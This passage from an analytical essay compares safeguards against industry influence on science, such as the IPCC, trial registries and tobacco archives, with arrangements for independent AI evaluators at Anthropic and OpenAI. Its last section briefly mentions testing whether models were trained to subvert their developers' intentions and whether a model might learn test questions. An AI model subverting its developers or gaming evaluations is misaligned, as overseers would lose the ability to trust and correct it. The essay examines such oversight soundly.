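Litigation is a powerful safeguard because a judge can punish a company that refuses to comply, but it is slow. The 1998 settlements came 44 years after the Frank Statement, and appeals delayed the tobacco companies' corrective statements until 2017. Litigation also requires someone who can prove an injury and afford to sue a large company.

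Companies also learned from these cases. Legg and colleagues list several legal ways to keep evidence out of court, such as doing research in countries where lawsuits are less likely, limiting what staff write to one another, storing documents where opposing lawyers won't find them, and secretly paying plaintiffs to settle. Some of these practices have innocent uses, such as protecting trade secrets. The threat of disclosure may therefore discourage some companies from deceiving the public but lead others only to keep fewer written records.

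### Keeping the tobacco industry out

Separation means keeping an interested party out of decisions rather than trying to detect its influence. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary, hold those meetings in public where possible, and reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with them. The advice against voluntary agreements addresses the tactic in the 1989 planning document, which showed companies using such agreements to prevent binding rules.

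Article 5.3 probably makes that tactic harder, but its effect on smoking is hard to measure. Countries that joined the treaty also raised taxes and restricted advertising, so nobody can attribute a fall in smoking to Article 5.3 alone. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Companies can get around the rule by having someone else speak for them. Smith and McDaniel describe campaigns in which a police representative says a proposed policy will increase smuggling and a social reformer says it will hurt the poor. Either may be sincere, and officials who refuse to listen to anyone who agrees with a tobacco company would miss some good objections, but they need to know who is paying the speaker. In 2017 Philip Morris International funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which described itself as independent. The World Health Organization refused to work with it and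 urged governments to do the same.

Some journals apply a similar separation to research. *PLOS Medicine* stopped considering papers funded by tobacco companies in 2010, and *The BMJ* did so in 2013. These bans can exclude sound research. The tobacco companies supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work on asbestos was correct and important. Judging a paper by its sponsor is also the genetic fallacy. A ban may also send the research to less careful journals that favor the industry.

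Defenders of the bans can reply that reviewers see one paper at a time, so they can't correct for a company that publishes only its favourable studies. This is a good argument for the bans on the tobacco industry, which a court found had deceived the public for 50 years. It is weaker for industries without such a record. A similar ban in AI would also exclude much of the evidence, because developers control access to the most capable models.

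### The IPCC and the EPA's dismissed panel

Opponents of regulation can also select a few studies and say that scientists disagree. A standing assessment body addresses this by reviewing the whole literature at regular intervals, under its own rules, set beforehand. One such body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), does no research of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate the scientists who write each report, and the IPCC does not pay them. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must respond to every comment, review editors check that they do, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses. The 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000 comments.

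Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Any government can object to a sentence, but the scientists can refuse changes that contradict the full report. Governments do weaken or remove some statements, but once they have approved the summary, it is harder for them to reject it later.

In June 1996, Frederick Seitz of the Marshall Institute attacked the procedure, accusing Ben Santer, a lead author, of deleting passages about uncertainty after other scientists had approved his chapter. Santer and his colleagues replied that IPCC rules required them to revise the chapter in response to comments. Santer's defence was sound, but the dispute showed that outsiders needed a better way to check such revisions. The IPCC later introduced review editors.

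In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could get Robert Watson replaced as chairman of the IPCC. The following year, member governments elected Rajendra Pachauri instead, with American support. The memo shows what the lobbyist wanted, but it doesn't prove that the request decided the vote, since Pachauri had many other supporters. The change of chairman didn't lead to a more comforting report, and in 2007 the panel called the warming of the climate "unequivocal".

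The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly suggested that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but their comments were not properly addressed. After critics pointed out the mistake, the IPCC admitted it in 2010, and an outside review by the world's science academies recommended stronger checks. In response, the panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the following year.

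A body that answers to one government is easier to attack. In 2018 the EPA dismissed its panel of experts on airborne particles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (2019), 20 of the scientists met anyway and recommended stricter limits. The EPA's own advisory committee, CASAC (2019), asked the agency to reappoint the old panel or appoint one with similar expertise. E&E News reports that an industry consultant chaired this committee and that all its members were recent appointees, so the request is hard to dismiss as the work of the agency's opponents. Meeting independently preserved the scientists' advice but did not restore their official role, and the EPA kept its existing limits in 2020.

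### Famous advisers and declared interests

The Council for Tobacco Research had a board of respected scientists that was nominally a safeguard. Its first chairman, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, had been president of the University of Michigan. But the board had no control over the lawyers' "special projects" or what the companies told the public. The companies could cite the board's reputation while excluding the board from the decisions that mattered most to them. Outsiders can't rely on a board's reputation unless they know which decisions the board controls.

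Disclosure alone is another weak safeguard. Kaplan and Irvin found that all the later heart trials with a disclosure section reported a financial tie between industry and at least one author. Disclosure can't help readers decide which papers to trust when every paper reports such a tie.

Disclosure may make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave higher figures than those who did not, and the people estimating did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment did not test disclosure in medical journals, so it shows only that disclosure can backfire. Researchers still need disclosure to compare results by funder, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking.

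### Transparency rules that exclude good studies

Critics of the Six Cities study also tried to get its data by changing the law. In July 1997 a US House member proposed making government-funded researchers release their raw data within 90 days of first reporting a result, according to Thurston (1998). In 1998 Congress passed the Shelby Amendment, which opened data from federally funded research to public requests. The National Research Council notes that Congress held no public hearings on the amendment and that Harvard's refusal to release the Six Cities data helped prompt it.

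Supporters of the Shelby Amendment had a reasonable case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that scientists normally settle disputes by redoing each other's analyses, and that taxpayers had paid for the research. However, requesting data in order to misrepresent it is one of the 28 tactics Goldberg and Vandenberg list, and they name the law as one of the tools for it.

In 2018 the EPA proposed going further with a rule called Strengthening Transparency in Regulatory Science, which would have required the agency to publish the data behind the most important studies it used to set regulations. Rice, testifying for a medical society, explained that many studies of pollution and health use confidential patient records, which researchers can't publish, so the EPA would have had to disregard those studies. The rule could thus have excluded strong evidence of harm without anyone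 finding a mistake in that evidence.

*Open science, the replication crisis, and environmental public health* (2023) reports that prominent advocates of open data opposed the EPA's rule, which suggests that not all opponents were trying to avoid scrutiny. The paper also questions the agency's appeal to the "replication crisis", in which many published results fail to reappear when other scientists repeat the experiment. Public data would let people check the original calculations or try other methods, but only new studies can show whether a result reappears. The paper found little evidence either way on whether environmental health research had such a crisis.

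Another Cato Institute article concedes that the struggle "isn't really about transparency" and describes it as the latest round in a fight over the Six Cities study and one that used American Cancer Society data. The EPA used these two studies for all its estimates of deaths from air pollution.

The EPA completed a modified version of the rule in January 2021, and a federal court struck it down a few weeks later. When someone demands confidential data, it is useful to ask whether they would accept a check by an independent team that both sides trust. The Six Cities critics got such a check, yet decades later people linked to the fossil fuel industry were still complaining that the data weren't public. Similarly, in the dispute over the pesticide chlorpyrifos, Columbia University offered to let EPA staff reanalyse the original data in a secure facility, but the controversy continued. A critic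 may honestly distrust the checker, but should then be able to say who would be acceptable.

### What the safeguards that held had in common

The table compares control over three of the safeguards that held with control over two that failed.

| Body or rule | Who pays | Who can stop an unwelcome result |
|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and the motor industry, on five-year plans | Neither sponsor |
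| Public tobacco archive | The companies, under court orders, and a university library | Nobody, once the library has copies |
| IPCC | Many governments | No single government can stop the full report, but governments can weaken the summary |
| Tobacco council's advisory board | Tobacco companies | The board could not stop lawyers from running projects without it |
| EPA's particle panel | The EPA | The head of the EPA could dismiss the panel |

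Where safeguards held, the most important one was that the party that disliked a result could not veto it. Secure funding makes this independence credible, because a sponsor that can stop paying after an unwelcome result may not need a formal veto. The Health Effects Institute's funding is only partly secure, since either of its two main sponsors could refuse to renew it after five years. But the two often want opposite results, so if one left after an unwelcome finding, its motive would be fairly obvious.

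Trial registration, the Health Effects Institute and the IPCC also settled their rules before anybody knew the results. This makes it harder for either side to change the method after seeing which side the results favor. Needleman's open hearing had a similar advantage because both sides had to present their evidence to the same audience.

The people checking the evidence also need access to the original records. The Six Cities team checked the computer file against questionnaires and death certificates, and the Minnesota court made tobacco companies hand over papers that their lawyers wanted to withhold. The tobacco council's advisers could be honest and expert without seeing what the companies' own scientists knew.

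These common features come from a few well-known cases, so they do not prove that a new institution with the same features would succeed. They also do little to prevent industrial selection, because a funder can follow every rule and still choose researchers whose methods suit its interests. Public money helped in the case of the arrhythmia drugs. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a trial that measured cardiac deaths and arrests instead of heart rhythms, and the results, reported in 1991, showed that the drugs did harm.

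Governments can also accept a finding but give it less weight. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the EPA will stop putting a monetary value on better health when it sets air pollution limits. The agency can still count industry's costs in dollars, but it will not put a dollar value on the deaths that cleaner air prevents.

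## Rules for the independence of AI evaluators

Harvard gave the team that rechecked the Six Cities study access to the original records. AI evaluators need similar access to developers' unreleased models and internal test results, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit some as embedded evaluators. But the company being evaluated still decides which evaluators to admit, what they see and how long they stay.

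### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic says it has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

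METR's first large assessment under these terms estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees to the work, roughly half a year of one person's time. The team held about 15 interviews and METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model usage.

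In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

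That is a plausible reason, and the redactions did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the more evidence a company removes, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

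Disclosing redactions also lets outsiders track them over time. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. Redactions that keep growing, or that fall mostly on unwelcome findings, would be a warning sign, but one heavily redacted report is not enough to show either pattern.

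### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The four jobs differ considerably under the OpenAI terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work resembles contract work, and it is closer to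 consulting than to an audit.

The table sets out the terms of three of the five arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, according to Anthropic | Limited to agreed questions | A few models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
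| Other limits on publication | None that amounts to a veto | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May the evaluator describe the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest, so the company under assessment helps decide whether its assessors are impartial. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse without a good reason.

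The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. Outsiders can already test released models, so one of the main reasons to embed an evaluator is to learn about the models they cannot reach. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that is useful only if the committee has the power to act on them, which the tobacco companies' advisory board did not.

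Apollo's rule about conversations with staff has an innocent purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may pass on gossip, but it is harder to defend alongside another rule. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would therefore find out before the employee could report that managers are hiding a problem. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

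OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Some limits are fair in a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain those limits publicly an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI's next round of assessments has the same limits, calling it a pilot will be a less convincing explanation.

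Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Software companies often ask for the same thing, because criminals could exploit an unrepaired flaw. This reason applies to a way of getting past a model's safeguards, but not to a finding that the company's own tests were weak. A fixed maximum delay would stop a company from using repairs as an excuse to keep postponing publication.

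### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard for independent evaluations in December 2025. The standard, called AEF-1, includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish. Its main rules on independence are these:

- **Control (section 2.2).** The company that provides the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
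- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation.
- **Ownership (section 2.4(3)).** The evaluator must disclose shareholdings, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator.
- **Employment (section 2.4(5)).** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the tested company or its direct competitors.

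In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum added an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people had signed by the time it appeared. The letter is stricter than AEF-1 in some ways. Under its conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, or do other significant business with them. Accenture may not meet the last condition, because it evaluates Anthropic's models and also helps its consulting clients use them.

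The Forum's members have an interest in a standard that lets them call themselves independent. They also know more about testing AI than almost anyone else, so it makes sense for them to write the technical parts. Writing the rules on conflicts of interest takes less technical knowledge, and medical journals have decades of experience with such rules.

### Bak-Coleman's critiques

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the earlier paper on industry influence in technology research, makes this complaint in two blog posts. The first is about who funds and staffs the evaluators. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. The second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines that standard and finds several gaps.

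The clearest is in the employment rule, because the word "simultaneously" leaves out people who left a company last month or are about to join it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
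- Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, joined METR and is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his old job.
- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

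The job talks are the most worrying, because that evaluator could personally gain from pleasing Anthropic. However, METR disclosed this conflict in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, even though the checklist did not cover it. It would have been better to take the evaluator off the assessment while the talks lasted.

The other two cases are less clear. Cunningham's complaints about his old team might make him too hard on OpenAI, and readers should know about them whether or not they do. A ban on everyone who has worked for an AI company in the past four years would exclude many people who understand how these companies work, but a line of disclosure takes almost no effort.

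AEF-1's rule on control applies only to the company that provides the system, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar the arrangement, and there is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Goodfire also has ties to OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report Mowshowitz cites. American heart associations take a sensible middle course with experts who write treatment guidelines, letting those with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

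Another gap concerns relatives. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company and then founds an organisation that evaluates that company. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this, but the general rule in section 2.4 would if the evaluator applied it honestly, because a sister's shares are a potential conflict of interest. The fault is therefore mainly in the checklist, which could also ask about siblings, partners and close friends.

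Bak-Coleman's last two objections, about future access and donors' investments, are harder to fix with a better disclosure form. An evaluator that wants to come back has a reason to be gentle. Suppose it expects to be considered for ten more assessments, and a harsh report would cut its chance of getting each one from 80 to 50 per cent. It would lose three assessments on average, even if nobody at the company had made a threat. Disclosure can't remove this pressure, because every embedded evaluator is under it. Only a rule that stops the company from choosing its evaluator would remove it.

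### Whether METR's donors and friendships compromise it

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell's investors funded the groups that inspected those companies. He says his point is about this structure, not about anyone's intentions.

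During the campaign against METR that September, Bass (2026) made a more extreme version of the charge on X. The post claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" because Good Ventures, the foundation to which Dustin Moskovitz gave his Anthropic shares, funds much of the AI safety field. Bass values those shares at more than $7.7 billion.

The payroll claim is wrong if it means that Anthropic pays METR, but METR does benefit from the free tokens. METR says on its website that it uses companies' tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they support its general work. Publishing the tokens' value would help readers judge how much METR depends on them.

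The effect of the donors' shares is harder to assess. If a critical report reduced the price of Anthropic's shares by 1 per cent, a foundation holding $7.7 billion of them would lose $77 million on paper. But a group it supports would hardly notice, because even if the foundation cut every grant by 1 per cent, a group that received $10 million a year (an invented figure) would lose only $100,000. The greater danger is that donors choose people who already share their outlook, as in industrial selection. Since these donors worry about AI catastrophe, their choices could make evaluators too alarmed about AI in general as well as too trusting of Anthropic.

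Bass believes that METR is doom-mongering and that it is loyal to Anthropic. His charge is difficult to test because he could cite an alarming METR report as evidence of doom-mongering and a reassuring one as evidence of loyalty.

The social ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. In an earlier report, it wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but concludes that it isn't meaningfully independent. He points out that accountants would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

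Under METR's own policy, staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many reasonable people would trust METR somewhat less after reading about the friendships and the shared offices. By its own test, METR should keep staff with close ties to Anthropic off assessments of Anthropic, or have someone without such ties check their work.

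This doesn't mean METR's findings are biased, and there is some evidence that they are not. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR wrote that if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It published its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what had changed after Anthropic responded.

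In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company would rather not see either criticism published, but METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion both times, and critics may reasonably ask whether an evaluator without friends there would have done so. Anthropic could answer them by giving the same private evidence to a second evaluator with different donors and no social ties, and letting both publish their findings before discussing them with each other.

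### Government institutes and new laws

Public bodies don't depend on donors who own AI shares. An international network of government AI institutes has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), it has since changed its name and refocused on the science of evaluation, partly to support "confident adoption" of AI.

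The new name doesn't show that anyone has suppressed a finding, and better measurement would help everyone. But a government that wants its citizens to adopt AI has an interest too, and it can change an institute's priorities, much as the EPA dismissed its panel on airborne particles. The institutes and the private evaluators are also not entirely separate checks, because METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

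The International AI Safety Report is the field's nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations advise the writers. The writers decide what it says, so governments cannot weaken the text line by line. Like the IPCC, they review published research and do not test models themselves, so the report will lack any results that companies withhold.

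Several new laws require companies to produce some of the missing evidence. California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks and incident reports, and it protects employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. That list doesn't include embedded evaluators, so the law offers little help to an OpenAI employee who would rather talk to Apollo. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

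The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law that is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A legally required audit is harder to cancel than a voluntary pilot, but an auditor that a developer can choose and replace still has a reason to be lenient.

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company therefore can't prevent an unwelcome finding just by refusing the Commission access. The Commission will need enough skilled staff to use these powers well, but the companies can pay such staff much more.

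The table compares these arrangements with the features that helped safeguards hold in other fields.

| What helped elsewhere | Voluntary embedding | Public bodies and laws |
|---|---|---|
| The party that dislikes a result can't stop it | Companies can't veto conclusions about released models, but they can remove evidence | Developers have no veto over the Commission's evaluations |
| Secure funding | Donations, with free computing from the companies | Public budgets, which politicians can cut |
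| Rules set before anyone knows the results | Some evaluators announce their questions in advance | Developers must publish safety frameworks |
| Access to original records | Partial, and the company can end it | EU powers now, and Illinois audits from 2028 |

### A registry and a common fund

AI evaluation still has no equivalent of the medical trial registries. Before testing began, a registry would record the model, the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold for concern. The evaluator or developer would then have to report every registered test, including those it abandoned. Some plans would have to stay secret, since a model might learn the questions or a criminal might learn the method. The evaluator could deposit those plans with a government institute and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match the plan if anybody altered it.

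Embedded evaluators could check that a developer had not run a test in private before registering it. They would compare the registry with the company's computing records, which show when staff tested each model.

A few evaluators already do part of this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and report their findings publicly. OpenAI has published the four claims that Apollo will assess, including that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions. Readers can therefore check later whether Apollo assessed all four, but they can't yet check whether it changed its methods along the way, because a claim doesn't specify how many tests to run or what result would disprove it.

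Evaluators can be useful without working inside the company whose model they test. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop called for standard methods and legal protection for outside evaluators. Without legal protection, a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a released model may hesitate to publish for fear of a lawsuit.

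Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because charitable donations are too unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. A common fund would stop a single developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding payment, and would make evaluators less dependent on donors who own AI shares.

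Pooling companies' money is not enough to make evaluators independent. The Council for Tobacco Research was also a common fund, but its funders all wanted the same answer. The Health Effects Institute's two main sponsors often wanted opposite answers. An AI fund would need a similar counterweight, such as public money for half the budget and a board that the companies couldn't appoint alone. If the fund also assigned evaluators to companies, an evaluator that wrote a harsh report would have much less reason to fear losing its next assessment.
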